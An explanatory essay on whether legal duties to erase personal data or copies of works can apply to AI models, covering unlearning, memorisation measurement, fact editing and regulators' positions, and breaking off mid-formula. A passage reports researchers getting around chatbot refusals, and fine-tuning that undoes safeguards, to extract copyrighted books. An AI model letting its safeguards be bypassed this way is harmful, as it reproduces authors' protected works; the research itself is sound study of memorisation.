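# Can Legal Duties to Erase Be Stated in Units That AI Models Store?

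## What do erasure laws demand, and what is a trained model?

A duty to erase is a legal obligation to destroy information or a copy of a work. In data protection law, the duty arises when a person demands that an organisation delete what it holds about them, under what is widely known as the right to be forgotten. In copyright law, it arises when a court orders an infringer to destroy unlawful copies. Both duties are simple to picture with a filing cabinet or a customer database, but harder to picture with an AI model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, which its developers arrived at by processing text or images from a great many people. Legislators wrote erasure law in terms of persons and works, while engineers deal in training examples and numbers, and it is unclear how far anyone can restate the legal duties in the engineers'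 terms.

### The legal duties

The best-known duty to erase is in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It entitles a data subject, the person whom the data concern, to have a controller, the body that decides how and why to process the data, erase them "without undue delay". At least one of six grounds must apply:

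- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them
- the person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal basis
- the person objects to the processing, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue (for direct marketing, the objection alone is enough)
- the processing was unlawful
- another law requires erasure
- the controller collected the data when offering an online service to a child

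Even then, the controller may keep data that it needs for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It may also keep data for archiving, research or statistics, but only so far as erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it.

Article 12 of the GDPR requires the controller to report what it has done within one month, though it may take two more months for complex or numerous requests. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the period is the same. Under the UK version's chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*, the period starts with the request or, if later, when the controller receives any proof of identity or fee it has required.

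The basic duty to erase in Article 17 makes no allowance for cost or technical difficulty. The article mentions cost and available technology only in the paragraph on data the controller has made public, where they limit the steps it must take to tell other controllers about the request. A developer who thinks erasing data from a model is too expensive therefore needs another legal basis for that argument.

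The duty to erase applies to "personal data", which Article 4 of the Regulation defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if others can pick them out directly or indirectly, by a name, a number, a location or some feature of their physical, economic or social identity. A remark that the head teacher of a certain village school was off sick all spring is therefore personal data even though it contains no name, whether it is in a spreadsheet, an email or a recording. The Regulation has a term for a storage arrangement, the "filing system", but the term matters only where people handle data without automated means, as with paper files. Article 4 contains 26 definitions but does not define erasure. It lists erasure alongside "destruction" as an example of processing, which suggests that the drafters did not think the two identical.

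A pending EU reform may change none of this. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on when someone counts as identifiable. Talks with the European Parliament had not yet begun.

California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines personal information similarly. It includes whatever "could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, with a particular consumer or household", as quoted by Mahoney (2024), an official of the state's privacy regulator, in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*. But the right to delete is narrower than the European one. It covers only information that the business "has collected from the consumer", according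 to the statutory text reproduced on the law firm Greenberg Traurig's page *Sec. 5. Consumers’ Right to Delete Personal Information*. The Act also excludes publicly available information altogether. A stranger's public blog post about a Californian would be personal data in Europe, but it probably falls outside California's right to delete on both counts.

The regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, has issued rules on what counts as deletion. Under the version in force since January 2026 (CPPA, 2026), a business has 45 days to respond to a request, or 90 if it explains the delay. It can comply by permanently erasing the information from its existing systems, by deidentifying it, or by aggregating it. Deidentifying and aggregating need not destroy the underlying material, because information is no longer personal once its link to the person is cut. A business need not apply the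 request to backups until someone restores them or next uses them commercially. If it refuses a request, it must explain why in detail, and possible reasons include that compliance would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

California's legislators came closest to naming a storage format. Francis, Do and Gray's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* describes an amendment of September 2024, AB 1008, that lists formats in which personal information can exist. The list runs from paper documents and vinyl records to compressed files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". In an earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* summarises, the last item was "the model weights of artificial neural networks", which are the numbers that a model stores. The legislature thus replaced a stored unit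 with a description of what a system can produce.

Copyright protects a work, such as a novel or a photograph, as its author expressed it, but not the facts and ideas in it. Courts can forbid further infringement by injunction and order the destruction of infringing copies, but they cannot destroy the work itself, which is an abstraction. In the United States, section 502 of the Copyright Act provides for injunctions and section 503 for destruction, which can extend to masters, film negatives and other articles that could be used to make more copies. EU and UK law provide for comparable orders. Judges have discretion over these remedies, whereas Article 17 of the GDPR requires a controller to erase personal data as soon as a ground for erasure applies and no exception does.

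American law also defines a "copy" by its relation to a work, rather than as a unit of storage: a copy is a material object in which someone has fixed the work, "by any method now known or later developed", and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. A printed page and a hard drive both qualify. People dispute whether the numbers in a model do and, separately, whether those numbers are personal data.

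### How training works

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It computes its output by combining the input with numbers called parameters, or weights, often many billions of them. These numbers start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. Training improves them by repeating one short cycle.

Software splits each document into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The correct next token is already in the document, so no human has to supply it. Francis and colleagues use the name "Tom Cruise" as their example. Suppose the model gives "Cruise" a probability of 0.02 after "Tom". The training program turns this into an error score called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm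 of the probability. Here the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. The program then calculates which way a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and shifts the parameters slightly in that direction. If the probability later rises to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1.

In its simplest form, the whole cycle fits in one line:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/n) · Σ ∇L(xᵢ, θₜ)

Here θₜ is the full set of parameters at step t, x₁ to xₙ are the training examples in that step's batch, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes that show how the loss changes with each parameter, and η is a small step size. The program then moves on to the next batch. Image generators commonly learn a different task, removing noise that software has added to pictures, but their training also works by measuring the error and adjusting the parameters to reduce it.

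Training on a document shifts the model's numbers, on top of the shifts from the rest of the training data, without saving a separate copy of the document. Developers and outsiders can still get some passages back out of the model exactly or nearly so, and researchers call these passages memorised. Even a memorised passage has no single location in the model.

The main difference between a model and a database is that a database keeps each customer's details in a row with a key. An operator can find and delete row 4,071, confirm that a search for it returns nothing, and know that row 4,072 is unchanged. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a 2024 paper by Bogen, Cooper and other computer scientists and lawyers, argues that nobody can cleanly identify, target and delete a specific example in a model's parameters. Training on one example changes many parameters, which many other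 examples also change.

Keeping a log of every shift and subtracting those that came from one person's documents would remove the documents' direct contribution, but not their indirect effect on the rest of training. As the formula above shows, the slopes at each step depend on the current parameters, which the documents have already altered, so every later shift would have been somewhat different without them.

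### Removal and suppression

Engineers' attempts at a substitute are called machine unlearning. These methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had not learned something. They usually start from a forget set, a list of the training examples, facts or prompts to target. Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that the term now covers. Removal means ending the influence of chosen training data on the parameters. Suppression means making chosen content less likely to appear in outputs, whatever the parameters hold.

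The standard for removal is retraining from scratch, in which the developer deletes the chosen examples from the training set and trains a new model on the rest. This guarantees removal, because data that was not used in training cannot have shaped the new model. But retraining the largest models is often prohibitively expensive, and a developer might receive thousands of requests. Bogen and colleagues note that the developer could collect requests and retrain at intervals. It would still have to retrain many times.

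Lawyers disagree on whether a data subject can demand full retraining. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the GDPR's rights to correction and erasure in machine learning, sets out both positions. Juliussen and colleagues argue that Article 17 gives a legal basis for the demand because full retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee. The French data protection authority, CNIL, concludes that a controller may in principle reject the request because of the very high cost, although the basic duty in Article 17 does not mention cost.

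Successful removal does not guarantee suppression. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training set, retrain, and still have a model that draws a very similar character, because models generalise beyond their training examples. Information that a model derives from many examples, with no single one as its source, is called latent information, and deleting listed examples does not reliably remove it.

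Suppression doesn't remove data from a model either. A filter that blocks a woman's home address from appearing in answers leaves the parameters unchanged. As Francis and colleagues point out, it may also oblige the company to keep the address it has a duty to erase, because the filter needs something to compare the answers with.

Removing information and suppressing it are easy to confuse because a method can change a model's parameters and still only suppress the information. A legislative analysis of AB 1008, summarised by Francis and colleagues, suggested that a business could meet a deletion request by filtering inputs and outputs, leaving the person's information out of the training data, fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of examples), or editing its parameters directly. Only leaving the information out of the training data removes it, and for an existing model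 that means retraining. The analysis recommended fine-tuning and editing as ways to keep the system from outputting the information, which they can do even if the information is still in the model.

### Where the data can sit

A person who finds their address in a chatbot's answer cannot tell whether it came from the model or from another part of the system. Many systems search a collection of documents while composing an answer and give the model the relevant passages along with the user's question. If the address came from such a document, deleting the document solves the problem unless the model can also produce the address from its parameters.

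| Place | What is there | Can someone find and delete one person's entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Documents or images, raw and processed | Usually, by searching, as in any archive |
| Parameters | Numbers that the training examples have jointly shaped | No, there is no separate entry |
| Outputs | Text or images that the system generates on request | Only after someone has generated them; filters can block some later ones |
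| Search indexes and similar stores | Documents that the system looks up while answering | Yes |
| Chat logs | Users' inputs and the system's answers | Yes, by account or by searching |

Data moves between these places, which often belong to different companies. Graßhoff and colleagues trace the route from data providers to a developer, then to distributors and hosts, who may train the model further on their own data. Some operators reuse users' inputs and the system's outputs as new training data. Each adapted model can pass personal data to a company that the data subject has never heard of. An output can also contain a claim about a person that was in no training document, because the model invented or inferred it, and clearing the training set would not remove that claim.

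Anyone who drafts an erasure duty for AI has to choose among these objects. An entry in a training set is easy to name and delete, but deleting it doesn't change a model already trained on it. The whole model is also easy to name, but deleting it would remove the influence of thousands of other people's data along with one person's. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme and over-broad to read Article 17 as requiring this. A drafter can identify future outputs only by description, since they do not exist until someone prompts the system. The laws themselves describe the information about one person or the expression of one author, which may be present in the parameters without being any particular part of them. Which of these objects can a duty name so that a developer could carry it out and someone else could check?

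## In what form does a model hold what it learned?

Suppose a local newspaper interviewed a locksmith named Maria Keane, and a developer trained a language model on the article. Engineers could describe what the model learned from it in at least five different units.

| Unit | In this example | How researchers measure it | Documents behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of one example | The difference that the interview made to the parameters | Compare models trained with and without it | One |
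| Memorised passage | A paragraph of the interview that the model can reproduce | Calculate how likely the model is to generate it | One, or many copies |
| Fact | Keane was born in Cork | Check whether the model rates the true answer above false ones | Anything from one to thousands, usually unknown |
| Concept | Keane herself, with everything the model associates with her | Test many linked facts | Many, without a clear limit |
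| Capability | Explaining how to open a lock without a key | Set tasks and score the answers | Too many to list |

Keane would probably care most about the facts, and the newspaper about the passage. But all five units describe the same numbers, and a change aimed at one can affect the others.

### The influence of one example

The cleanest way to define an example's influence is to compare two training runs. If a training procedure A turns a dataset D into parameters A(D), the influence of example x on some measurable quantity f is

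E[f(A(D))] − E[f(A(D without x))]

Here f could be the model's loss on the text of the interview. E is the average over many runs. The comparison uses an average because training involves random choices, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the batches, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters.

No developer could afford to retrain a large model without each of its training documents in turn. Some methods estimate the difference a document makes without retraining, but only approximately. Outsiders can attempt the more modest task of membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training set. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites studies in which such methods did barely better than chance on language models, especially with short texts. A text can therefore change a model's parameters without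 outsiders being able to detect it.

A training document's influence is how much the model would change if that document were left out. This influence has a known source, which makes it attractive to anyone drafting a duty to erase. But it is spread across the parameters, and it can be close to zero even for text that the model reproduces perfectly. If 500 websites carry the same interview, leaving out one copy changes the model very little.

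### Memorised passages

A model usually spreads its probability over many possible continuations of a prompt, but when it has memorised a text, one continuation is far more likely than the rest. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, compare this to a weighted die that lands on three 95% of the time. In their example, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is given "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", from the opening of the first Harry Potter book. It assigns a very high probability to the novel's next token, then to the one after that, and so on.

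Lemley and Cooper stress that a model can reduce most of its training data to general patterns and still preserve some of it almost perfectly. A model is far smaller than its training data. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said that the company had compressed two billion images, totaling 100 terabytes, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is an average of one or two bytes per image, so the file can't contain a copy of each. It could still contain copies of some, because training doesn't have to compress every image equally.

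Nobody can look up a memorised passage in a model's parameters. Lemley and Cooper point out that the people who build models typically don't know what information the models retain or where, so companies aren't hiding the passage's location. Researchers therefore look for memorised text by extraction, which means getting the model to output it.

The standard test for memorization takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Early studies ran the test once per passage and always picked the most likely next token (greedy decoding), so each passage either passed or failed. Chatbots usually choose among likely tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce the passage on one try and something else on the next. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) therefore redefined extraction as a probability over repeated tries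 in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*.

The probability p of getting the right ending in a single try is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prompt, tokens 1 to 49)

If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, the probability p of generating the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. p is high only if the model gives almost every correct token a probability near 100%. A researcher who has the parameters can calculate p in one pass through the text, without generating anything.

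The chance that all of n independent tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and 99% after 459. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the same relation solved for n, the number of tries needed to reach a chance of success q: n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p). With p = 0.001, reaching 99% takes 4,603 tries.

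At p = 0.01, an inspector who tried the prompt 100 times would have a 37% chance of never seeing the memorized text. The text would be more likely to appear among a company's millions of users, since some of them may well send a similar prompt.

Exact matching also misses many near-verbatim copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model produces the exact ending of one passage with a probability of 14.3%, and two trivially different versions with probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%. Counting all three gives a risk of at least 35.8%. Across a sample of Wikipedia text, allowing for small differences raised the share of extractable sequences from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. For a passage with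 a probability of 0.001, a reliable estimate by sampling takes about 100,000 tries. Their search algorithm calculates a guaranteed minimum with about as much computation as 20 tries.

### When an output proves memorisation

A model can also produce text from its training set without having memorised it. In the simplest case, the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. In a more realistic case, the text is a short or predictable phrase that any competent model would complete correctly.

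Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose to settle the matter with a control group. They run the same procedure on comparable text that was not in the training set, which the model cannot have memorised. If N control passages are available and k of them score at least as high as the suspect passage, they calculate

(1 + k) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 controls scores as high as the passage, the result is 0.001. A model that had not memorised the passage would give a result that low at most once in a thousand times, provided that the controls are comparable. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition, which is hard to meet because few texts resemble a famous novel in every respect except having been in the training set.

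The controls made a large difference for short passages. When the researchers asked OLMo 2 32B for ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages, it reproduced 7.5% of those from its training data, and it reproduced those from outside its training data about a quarter as often. Counting every match as memorised would therefore have overstated the total considerably.

For longer passages, tests with the controls found more memorisation than earlier tests had. With 50-token endings from books, Llama 3.1 70B gave unseen text such low probabilities that a value between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, was enough to show memorisation. By the formula above, someone would need around 10²¹ tries to have a fair chance of seeing a passage with p = 10⁻²¹. Such a passage has left a measurable trace in the parameters, but no user will ever see it from that prompt.

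Cooper and colleagues reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that pass the comparison and are also almost certain to appear within a realistic number of tries. A duty to erase everything held in the parameters would cover far more text than a duty to erase only what can be extracted. Under either duty, it is harder to prove that a passage is absent than that it is present, because a passage that fails the comparison may still be in the model in a form that the chosen prompts don't bring out.

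### Whole books

Lawsuits concern particular works, but developers usually report the average share of training text that a model reproduces. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured reproduction book by book. They tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that several developers have used for training. The researchers drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

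Their program moved through each book ten characters at a time. At every stop, it took 100 tokens and calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50, would produce exactly the other 50. A book's extraction coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one 50-token ending with a probability above a chosen threshold. The results below are for the first Harry Potter book and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta.

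| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | At p ≥ 10% | At p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

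All three models had both books in their training data. Most of the 200 books looked like *Sandman Slim* on most of the models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, on average, only about 0.6% of the sequences sampled from Books3, but nearly all of Harry Potter and of Orwell's *1984*. An author can therefore infer almost nothing about their own book from the average.

How much of a book can be extracted also depends on the test. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with prompts of 800 tokens. They counted every ending that the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing. They checked for false alarms with books published after the model's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no ending came near the 0.1% threshold. The later work with control groups suggests that this threshold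 was much stricter than necessary, so the percentages probably underestimate what the models had memorised.

Extracting a book in fragments requires a copy of the book, because the prompts come from it. The researchers therefore also tried to make Llama 3.1 70B write out Harry Potter on its own. They gave it the first few words and fed its output back to it, adding only a chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. It produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting.

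Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing their training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems on thirteen books in August and September 2025. They gave each system the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get around the refusals. They then measured how much of each book the output reproduced in near-exact stretches of at least 100 words.

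The best runs extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most runs on other copyrighted books extracted 10% or less. The settings differed between systems, so these figures can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1's low figure is weak evidence about how much of the book its parameters hold, because the system refused to continue after the first chapter. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training can make production models output long passages of books that their safeguards normally block.

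### Repetition and near-duplicates

Repetition is almost certainly part of the reason Harry Potter was memorised and *Sandman Slim* was not. Each time training reaches another copy of a sentence, it raises the probability of the same tokens. According to Staufer, removing duplicates from the training data significantly reduces memorisation, while more passes through the data increase it.

The book study by Cooper and colleagues shows how a model can learn passages of a book from other texts that repeat them. Microsoft's Phi 4 had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it reproduced four short stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations that the model had very probably seen elsewhere, including a passage from the King James Bible and a line from a speech Barack Obama gave in 2004. The seven largest models in the study had all memorised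 the same two regions of Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines that many websites quote. If a developer deleted the novel from the training set and retrained, the new model might well still reproduce those lines.

A reprint of a passage with different punctuation trains the model on practically the same sequence. In their work on control groups, Cooper and colleagues therefore treat a passage as part of the training set if the set contains anything sufficiently close to it. The researcher decides what is close enough by choosing a measure of difference and a limit. A legal duty to remove a passage would need a similar choice, since deleting only exact copies could leave nearly identical ones in the training set.

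Repetition only partly explains memorisation. Models of similar size from different companies differ greatly in how much of the same book can be extracted from them, even where the company very likely had the whole text. Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction coverage of about 49% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Lemley and Cooper conclude that researchers still can't say in general when or why memorisation occurs.

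Some evidence seems to point the other way. Staufer cites work by Zhang and colleagues for the claim that models are more likely to memorise rare sequences. The findings conflict largely because they rest on different measures. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions change when its developer omits a particular document. Omitting a rare document can change them a great deal, but omitting one of 500 copies hardly changes them at all, however well the model reproduces the text.

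### Facts about people

A test for passages is a poor way to find facts, because people can state the same fact in many ways. Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, property and value, such as (Keane, place of birth, Cork). Staufer built a dataset called WikiMem from Wikidata, an open database of such triples, to measure which facts about named people a model holds. WikiMem covers 243 properties, including occupation, blood type and criminal convictions, and contains more than 5,000 sentence templates.

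Staufer then selected 200 people, 100 with a large presence on Wikipedia and 100 with a small one. The experiment tested 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, on five properties of each person: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. For each property, a program inserted the true value and 100 alternatives into eleven differently worded sentences, and calculated the probability the model assigned to each sentence.

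Raw probabilities would favour common answers. A model with no information about Keane will still rate "nurse" above "falconer". Staufer corrected for this in two ways, by comparing the result with a generic subject such as "this person" and with scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". With the weights used in the experiment, the generic terms cancel out, and the score for a value v is simply

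average NLL(scrambled names, v) − NLL(real name, v)

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, the same kind of loss used in training, summed over the sentence. A high score means the real name makes the sentence much more probable than the scrambled names do. If the true value has the highest score, Staufer counts the fact as memorised for that wording.

| Model | Well-known people | Lesser-known people |
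|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, share of facts held under the strict count | 38.8% | 22.4% |

The strict count includes a fact only if the true value comes first in all eleven wordings. If one wording is enough, Llama 3.1 8B held more than 80% of the facts about the well-known group. In many cases, the choice of count matters more than the choice of model. It also matters legally, because a person's data may be accessible even if only one phrasing of a question retrieves it.

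Size had a less regular effect. The smallest model held about 4% of the facts about lesser-known people. Llama 3.1 70B held 18.7%, less than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models mostly showed a wider gap between the true value and the alternatives. Mistral-Small-24B held none of the five facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, possibly because its developer had filtered the training data.

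These figures probably include some good guesses. "Jane" suggests a woman and a likely native language, and "Enaj" suggests neither, so comparing them measures what a model can infer from the name as well as what it holds about the person. Even the lesser-known people in the test had Wikidata entries, which most people who might ask for erasure don't have. The test also doesn't show which documents a fact came from.

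Sometimes there may be no such document. Staufer cites a 2023 study by Staab and colleagues in which large models inferred traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. The prompt contained the posts, and the models supplied general associations between wording and background. Deleting what a model holds about one of those people would not prevent the inference, because the associations come from other people's text.

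### Finding and editing a fact

If a fact had its own place in the parameters, an engineer could delete it there. Research in the early 2020s made this look feasible. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) traces this research. In 2022, Dai and colleagues described "knowledge neurons" that could be used to edit facts. Meng and colleagues then developed ROME, which changes one fact at a time, and its successor, MEMIT, which changes thousands.

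ROME starts with a technique called causal tracing. Researchers give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and record the intermediate numbers that it computes on the way to "Paris". Next, they add noise to the part that represents the Eiffel Tower, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. Then they put the original intermediate numbers back, a few at a time, and see which ones restore "Paris". If numbers in a certain layer do so, that layer plays a part in recalling the fact. (A layer is one of the successive stages of computation in a model.)

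The edit itself changes one matrix of parameters, W, in a chosen layer:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

The vector v determines which inputs trigger the change, and u determines what the change adds to the output. After the edit, the model might answer "Rome". For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns, 20,000 numbers are enough to describe the edit, but it can alter all 64 million entries. The edit adds something that redirects the answer, rather than finding the old fact and removing it.

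Causal tracing shows that a layer is involved when the model produces the answer, but not that the layer stores the fact or is the best place to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers and found that tracing results gave almost no guidance on which layer would work best. Edits could succeed in layers that tracing had not singled out.

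It is hard to erase a fact by finding where a model stores it, because the model's answer depends on a long chain of computation and a change at any of many points in the chain can alter it. A successful edit therefore shows only that the engineer found one of those points. The model may still produce the old answer by another route, for example when someone asks the question backwards or in another language. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has also tested for what remains of the old association.

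### Concepts and capabilities

A request to erase a person is broader than a request to erase a fact. Yamashita and colleagues define a concept as an entity together with every triple in which it appears as subject or object. For Harry Potter, the set would include (Harry Potter, studied at, Hogwarts) and (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). The definition is precise, but applying it raises two problems.

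One problem is that concepts overlap. The triple about Voldemort's defeat is as much about Voldemort as about Harry Potter, so removing one character takes away part of the other. The same is true of real people. If Keane trained an apprentice, that fact is about both of them. The other problem is finding everything about an entity. Documents about it are scattered through the training set, and it is often unclear which of them contributed. Yamashita and colleagues avoid searching for them by asking the model for triples about the entity, but this finds only what the model happens to output.

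Measurement has the same limit. Their formal requirement is that no prompt should lead the model to supply any of the listed facts, but they acknowledge that nobody can check every prompt. Instead, they test whether the model names the entity when given a description of it, and whether it supplies the entity's attributes when given the name.

This definition doesn't cover capabilities. Yamashita and colleagues leave procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, to future work. A capability is something a model can do, and researchers measure it by setting tasks and scoring the results. The score depends on the tasks, the prompts and any tools the model can use, so a failure may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough.

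Engineers can weaken some capabilities by changing a model's parameters. Xu and colleagues describe methods that subtract parameter components associated with an unwanted behaviour. As with editing, success shows that the change affects the behaviour, but not whether the components contain the whole capability or anything else.

The sources of a capability are even harder to list. A model that can explain how to open Keane's locks might have learned this from locksmiths' manuals, or it might have worked it out from patents, physics textbooks and repair forums. Xu and colleagues note that both facts and capabilities may come from unknown records. One can at least search the training set for documents that state a fact, but the documents behind a capability may each be harmless by themselves.

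## Does a model contain personal data?

If Maria Keane asks a developer to erase her data, the developer can delete the newspaper interview from its training set. Whether it must also do something about the model depends on whether the parameters contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority says they don't. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, says they may, depending on what people can extract from the model. California's legislature has made the answer depend on what an AI system can output.

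### The argument that models store no personal data

The most detailed official case for this view is the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). Software splits text into fragments called tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also appear in many other words. Training then adjusts numbers that represent how tokens relate to each other. For example, they may reflect that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does ("Mühe" is German for "effort"). In the commissioner's view, these numbers capture patterns of language and nothing about a woman called Mia Müller.

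In the legal part of the argument, the commissioner compares tokens with things that the EU Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. The commissioner argues that, unlike these, tokens and the relationships between them do not point to a particular person or to something connected with one, so it makes no difference how easily someone could identify Müller. The Danish authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

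The commissioner accepts that people have extracted training data from some models, but doubts that this changes the legal position. An output can match the training data by coincidence. Attacks take expertise, and checking whether one has worked requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. Under the Court's case law, a way of identifying someone doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort, and breaking through a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany.

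On this view, Keane could demand erasure from the training set, from users' inputs and from the system's outputs, but not from the model. Data protection law would not apply to a company's storage of the model on its server. A company could even use a model that another company had trained unlawfully, although the company that trained it would still be responsible for the training. The view has a major practical advantage, because the duty to erase would cover only things that someone can find and delete.

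### What the parameters record

The argument about tokens would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data. A file containing the sentence "Mia Müller has lied" consists of character codes, none of which is about anyone, but their arrangement makes the file about Müller. A language model can likewise link a particular name to a particular fact, though the commissioner could object that it keeps only general relationships between fragments, not their arrangement. The model calculates the next token from all the preceding text, so it can give "Cork" a high probability after "Maria Keane was born in" and a low one after the same words with a different name. Staufer found differences of this kind even for some lesser-known people, and guesses from the sound of a name hardly explain all of them. A link between one woman's name and her birthplace is information about her.

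The commissioner also rejects a comparison between models and encrypted files, because no key can restore a model's whole training set the way a key restores every word of an encrypted file. That is true, but a person who requests erasure is concerned with her own data. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most books in its training data, yet it still produced a near-exact copy of the first Harry Potter book.

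The practical objections to extraction have weakened since 2024. Keane doesn't need the training set to check an answer about her birthplace. Extraction doesn't always require an attack, either. Ahmed and colleagues got long passages of books from two commercial chatbots by asking them to continue. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models by stating that they can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data.

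Others have looked for a position in between. Jensen, in *Data Subject Rights and Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes data from information. "3!" is only data, but it becomes information when someone adds "The number of children I have is". Jensen concludes that a trained model is technically not personal data, although it holds personal information. This is a useful description of a model, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because the GDPR defines personal data as "any information" relating to a person.

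The law firm VISCHER (2024) treats the prompt as the key that identifies the person. Lawyers then have to judge, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt. By this reasoning, the same model could contain personal data when it runs a public chatbot but none when it runs a program that only sorts invoices. A duty to erase would therefore apply to a particular use of the model and last only as long as that use.

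### The EDPB's test

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB for a common position because the national authorities had none. The EDPB replied that December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), and national authorities should take "utmost account" of it. The EDPB considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. These parameters differ from the original text but may still retain its information, and information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it.

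Some models can't be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data from their training. The EDPB's example is a model that a developer has fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to mimic it. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

- that someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
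- that someone obtains such data through queries, whether they mean to or not

Both must be insignificant "for any data subject", taking into account all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. If rᵢ is the likelihood that someone obtains personal data about person i by such means, the condition is that

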